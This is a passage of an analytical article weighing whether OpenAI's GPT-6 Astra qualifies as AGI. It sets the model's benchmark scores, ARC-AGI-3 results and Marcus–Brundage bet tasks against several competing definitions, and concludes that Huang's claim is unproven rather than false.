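4. The best evidence is ARC-AGI-3, where Astra scored 99.9% on held-out games with OpenAI's memory features and 62.7% on the standard harness.
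5. The human baseline for those games comes from members of the public who finished each level. OpenAI published no comparison between Astra and human professionals.
6. OpenAI had set no dated target for Astra. Sam Altman's year-end forecast concerns an internal system, and the announcement about the research intern named no model.
7. The ARC Prize Foundation ran its own test and declined to call Astra AGI. No outside body has certified the claim, and none of the evaluators working inside OpenAI has that task.

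Most of the work therefore lies in the third check, which means trying several definitions against the evidence.

### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, also assessed the claim a week after the launch. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), it collected tests of general intelligence that researchers had already proposed and looked for public results from Astra on each. This method prevents a claimant from choosing a convenient test, but the tests measure very different things, and many have no agreed pass mark.

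The list starts with Turing's imitation game. It includes the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain, and the Coffee Test, in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Other tests cover employment, video games, laboratory science and driving.

The society cites scores that OpenAI published for Astra. The table adds the best score by another model in OpenAI's own results.

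| Benchmark | OpenAI's category | Astra | Best other model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Academic | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Computer use | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Computer use | 59.3% | 55.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Academic | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 41.4% | 31.4% |

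Astra is close to perfect at very hard mathematics but scores well under half marks on AutomationBench, so its abilities are still uneven. Its OSWorld score of 72.6% includes partial credit, so it may have finished a smaller share of the tasks. OpenAI gives no human scores beside these figures, so the table doesn't show whether Astra does better or worse than an office worker would on the same computer tasks.

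AGI Society describes Astra's results as evidence on several dimensions of general intelligence, but says nobody has directly tested Astra on others. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models. Astra would need a robot to take the coffee-making test and a car to take the driving test, so a pass would be a result for the combined machine rather than for Astra alone. The society also says there is no generally accepted test for AGI, so its comparison is better evidence of what remains unknown than of whether Huang was right.

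### Borrowed evidence

It is reasonable to cite an earlier GPT model's success at the imitation game as evidence about Astra, but that result comes from a different system. Astra may well be better at conversation than the earlier model. But OpenAI trained it for professional work, and improving at that doesn't necessarily make a model better at passing for a person.

The result most likely to be wrongly credited to Astra is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, announced within days of Huang's post. According to AGI Society, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and verify it. OpenAI used thousands of agents to find it. The proof shows that OpenAI has a system that can solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics, but not that Astra can.

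Even if the model had been the same, the number of agents would matter. An aircraft manufacturer with thousands of engineers can design an airliner, but that doesn't mean any one of them could do it alone. Someone who subscribes to ChatGPT gets a model, not thousands of agents working together on a single problem.

Astra has mathematical results of its own. For more than a decade, the strongest result on small gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra "helped establish" a bound of 186. For unusually large gaps, Astra also improved part of a bound that had stood for more than 80 years. These results are fair evidence about Astra, although "helped" doesn't specify how much people contributed.

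Critics of the claim can also end up citing evidence about earlier models. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes an AI that ran a shop in San Francisco. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without enough thought and lost $62,000 in its first four months. The article appeared on 10 September, a week after OpenAI launched Astra, so an earlier model was probably running the shop for nearly all of that time. The economist Basil Halperin was also using an earlier model, GPT-5.6, when he spent three hours supervising a playlist transfer.

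A claim about what the public can now use should be based on the public version of Astra, which can differ from the version OpenAI tested. Astra scored 100% on one of OpenAI's main cybersecurity tests, which OpenAI ran without the safeguards it puts on the public product. The version customers received at launch refuses to create working attacks, even as a demonstration. OpenAI also warns that its test results may differ slightly from what people get in ChatGPT, because the instructions and tools are different.

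### The ten Marcus–Brundage tasks

Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, would like to see Astra try ten tasks he chose long before its launch. The tasks are part of a bet he made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October and was much more optimistic about AI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, the two agreed that eight would be "strong evidence" that AI had achieved the "general" part of AGI.

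| Task | Whose level | Public evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, laugh at the right moments, and explain its plot and characters | Ordinary adults | None in OpenAI's launch results |
| Do much the same for a new novel | Ordinary adults | Finds details in very long texts, which is not the same as interpreting them |
| Write engaging biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality, without inventing facts | Ordinary adults | OpenAI's internal test of how often it makes things up, which isn't specific to biographies |
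| Learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours, and solve its puzzles | Ordinary adults | Excellent results on ARC-AGI-3's small games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Experts | Praise from a legal AI company, quoted by OpenAI |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Experts | Mixed coding scores |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | The most proficient people | None in OpenAI's launch results |
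| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | The most proficient people | None in OpenAI's launch results |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries | The most proficient people | Results on prime gaps, which improve known bounds |
| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | The most proficient people | Helped to formalise the Navier–Stokes proof |

The AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human involvement. For the last task, a later clarification suggests giving the AI 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all of which it must convert correctly. The papers may rely only on results already in computer-readable libraries, or on results that someone could add with limited extra reading. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the bet would not depend on progress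 in robot hardware.

A panel of judges whom both men accept will decide the result, which may take months. The judges will assess whether AI could do each task at a modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of preparation. A task can therefore count even if no company has attempted it. Developers may adapt a system to a task to some extent, but ten separate systems would not satisfy the terms.

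The loser will donate to a charity of the winner's choice, giving $2,000 if Marcus loses or $20,000 if Brundage loses. Both have promised to donate their own amounts whatever happens, so the winner in effect directs all $22,000. Brundage is risking ten times as much as Marcus, which makes sense only if he thought his chance of winning was above about 91% (10 ÷ 11). According to a later note, readers should not infer Marcus's own confidence from the odds.

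Completing eight of the ten tasks is harder than it looks. An AI that did everything expected of ordinary adults and experts would complete six. If it could also formalise proofs, it would complete seven, and it would still need to produce a book, a screenplay or a discovery worthy of a major prize. One reader who commented on the bet thought these three tasks went beyond AGI and verged on superintelligence. Roytburg presents the list as things a well-educated adult can do, but very few such adults could write an Oscar-winning screenplay.

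Marcus and Brundage called completing eight tasks strong evidence of generality, not a minimum requirement for it. An AI that fails might therefore still be AGI, though passing would be very impressive. Halperin told Roytburg that, by this standard, "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". That is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it doesn't rule out AGI by an easier standard.

Nobody has established how many of the tasks AI could do by December 2026. On the day Astra launched, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. As of 5 December, no later count from Marcus or Brundage and no ruling from the judges had been found.

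Marcus is a party to the bet, and his "none" probably reflects a lack of formal attempts as well as AI's lack of ability. Much earlier, he had allowed for a higher number; *2025 in AI predictions* records his forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. An early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, while related questions gave AI a 99% chance of mastering the novel task before 2030 and a 90% chance of mastering the proof task. Those forecasters seem to have thought AI could manage some of the tasks but doubted it would manage eight in time.

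The bet is also about AI in general. If Astra could handle novels, games and proofs while another company's model discovered a new law of physics, the judges would have to decide whether the two systems were too separate to count together. Either way, the discovery would not count toward Astra's own total.

### Verdicts under six definitions

In the table below, "met" means that public evidence about Astra itself shows that it satisfies the criterion, and "not met" means that such evidence shows that it doesn't. "Untested" means that the evidence doesn't show either, so Astra might well satisfy some of these criteria.

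| Criterion | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | No published comparison with professionals, 41.4% on AutomationBench, and no body for physical work | Not met on a strict reading; untested on a lenient one |
| Huang's $1 billion company | No known example | Untested |
| Levels of AGI | Strong results on many computer tasks, mostly without human baselines | "Emerging" met; "Competent" untested |
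| Ten-ability score | No score in OpenAI's results, and doubtful long-term memory | Untested, but probably not met |
| Skill acquisition | Fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | Met for small games; untested for skills in general |
| Eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks | No ruling, and relevant evidence on only some tasks | Untested |

Astra fails the strict reading of the Charter because it has no body and can't do manual work. On the lenient reading, a good result on GDPval would be relevant, but OpenAI has not published one for Astra.

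Reliability is the main doubt even for office work. 虎嗅网 reports that GPT-6 can work independently for about 12 hours if a 50% success rate is acceptable, but for only about 70 minutes if it must succeed 80% of the time. An employer could still get a great deal of value from it by having someone split the work into short pieces and check each one, but the Charter's phrase "highly autonomous" seems to rule out that kind of supervision.

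According to Fortune's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026), the podcaster Lex Fridman originally proposed the billion-dollar company as a criterion, although Roytburg attributes it to Huang. Few companies become worth $1 billion within three months, so it means little that Astra has not built one. A success would also be hard to interpret. Investors might value a company at $1 billion because an AI founded it, and one good business would not show that the AI could do much else.

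Language models from about 2024 already rated "Emerging" on the Levels of AGI scale, and Astra is much better than they were. It may reach "Competent", the level of a median skilled adult, on tasks it can do at a computer. To confirm that, someone would first need to settle on a broad list of tasks and measure how well skilled adults do them.

The ten-ability definition requires full marks for every ability, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. Astra partly addresses this in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where it can keep notes between long stretches of work and search what happened earlier, though OpenAI described the feature as experimental. *A Definition of AGI* tests underlying abilities because systems can sometimes complete ordinary tasks through "compensatory strategies". Looking up notes may be such a strategy, like a person with amnesia relying on a diary, so it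 might earn Astra little credit for long-term memory.

ARC Prize defines AGI as covering every skill that people can learn, but ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence about only one kind of skill. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the benchmark measures "a very specific part of AGI" and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI. Astra's score on the standard harness also falls well short of what ARC Prize expects from a future AGI.

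### The best case for calling Astra AGI

The best argument for the claim is that one system did well at very different things, including some that were new to it. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra had no instructions and still usually needed fewer moves than the human baseline. It also invented a compact notation to keep track of each game. When researchers let it run code, ARC Prize observed it writing programs for a maze game, first to find routes, then to handle combat, then to predict where moving guards would go. This looks much more like learning than recalling answers from training data.

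The same model contributed to new results on prime numbers. Axios lists other examples from OpenAI, such as laying out a circuit board, building a 3D city and drafting a tax return. OpenAI chose those examples, so they show what Astra can do but not how often it succeeds. Still, few people could do all of them even once. If "general" means useful in many unrelated fields, there is a strong case for calling Astra general, and failing at some tasks doesn't disqualify it any more than it would a person.

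The research and advisory firm Forrester concluded that Astra is AGI, using criteria it had published in August 2025, 13 months before the model's launch. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* assesses tool-building, self-learning and collaboration. It credits Astra with tool-building because the model wrote software libraries during the games that no one had specified. Astra barely passes on self-learning because it loses what it has learned when a run ends, and Forrester calls collaboration "the thin leg".

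Forrester deserves credit for setting its criteria in advance. But its lowest stage of AGI covers a system that works within a specific domain under close supervision, which leaves out much of what people mean by "general". Forrester also has something to sell, as its article ends by inviting clients to book a session about how to prepare.

### The best case against

Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and that the post was an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". The criticism is fair, since the number of chips used to train a model is not evidence of whether it is AGI. But a badly supported claim can still be true, and Marcus objected to Huang's authority without addressing whether Astra is AGI.

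Marcus made the more substantial argument on launch day. In his view, the key question is how robustly Astra can model unfamiliar situations, and nobody outside OpenAI knew enough about the system to say. He expected it to do best where a computer can verify the answer and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He also complained that only enthusiasts, not sceptics, had received early access. He called Astra impressive and his own assessment very tentative, which makes his doubts more credible than a flat dismissal.

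OpenAI's figures fit his expectation fairly well. Astra's near-perfect scores come from mathematics, games and software attacks, where success is easy to check. It scores much lower on tests of automation and computer use, which are closer to ordinary work. This pattern, together with the drop in reliability on longer work and the lack of lasting learning, is a good reason to doubt that Astra could replace a typical office worker for a year. The pattern isn't proof, because the benchmarks also differ in difficulty.

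Other objections are less convincing. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings from independent researchers and benchmark creators that Astra's record scores depend on heavy optimisation of its prompts. That doesn't explain the ARC-AGI-3 result, because the adapted harness changed how Astra kept its memory and did not tell it how to play. 虎嗅网 argues that the disagreement itself proves AGI has not arrived, since nobody would dispute a milestone that AI had passed. But people who define AGI differently would still disagree even if they knew everything about the system.

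On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting that voluntary slowdowns would become common. The Next Web presents the two men as having opposite views of the same model. They may not disagree about its abilities, because someone who thought AGI had arrived could also want AI companies to slow down.

Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts from the ten-ability definition, which he helped to write, to the harder tasks in his bet. But Marcus made the bet in December 2024, about ten months before *A Definition of AGI* came out. He does now have two standards, though, and a model might earn full marks for all ten abilities without being able to write a prize-winning novel. It would help if Marcus explained in advance whether he would accept such a model as AGI.

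### What has changed since September

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 than GPT-6 Astra had. It is a different model despite the shared name, so it needs its own row for skill acquisition. The evidence in that row would be a little stronger, but the verdict would be the same because the games are no more like the real world than they were in September. The gain of almost eight points on the standard harness is more informative than the result with the adapter, where GPT-6 Astra had left almost no room for improvement.

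Live Science reports that OpenAI abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. That model may be more capable than GPT-6 Astra, but its existence can't settle whether GPT-6 Astra, the model Huang praised, is AGI. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November might interest the judges of the Marcus–Brundage bet, but Astra did not produce it.

Publishing some fairly routine results would change more rows than another record score would. Full GDPval results for Astra, with wins, ties and losses against professionals, could settle much of the question of whether it meets the lenient reading of the Charter. Outside researchers could fill the ten-ability row by assessing Astra on all ten abilities. For the Marcus–Brundage tasks, the judges could begin with the novel and proof tasks, which involve much less argument about taste than an Oscar-calibre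 screenplay.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

The answer depends on what the person asking means by AGI:

- If AGI means doing about as well as an unskilled adult across most mental tasks, Astra is AGI. So were language models from about 2024, which means that AGI did not arrive in September 2026.
- If it means being able to learn unfamiliar puzzle games as efficiently as people do, Astra qualifies with OpenAI's memory features. The makers of the games do not consider that enough for AGI.
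- If it means matching the median skilled adult on most work done at a computer, the answer is unknown. Astra might qualify, but OpenAI has not published the comparison with people that would show it.
- If it means having every mental ability of a well-educated adult, the answer is probably no, mainly because of long-term memory.
- If it means outperforming people at most paid work without supervision, including physical work, the answer is no.
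- If it means being able to create a $1 billion company, nobody knows, and a few more months without one would not be strong evidence either way.

Huang didn't say in his post which of these he meant. In its usual broad sense, AGI means AI with wide-ranging abilities at or above the human level. Astra clearly has the range, but the evidence that it reaches the human level across that range is still missing, so his claim is unproven rather than false.
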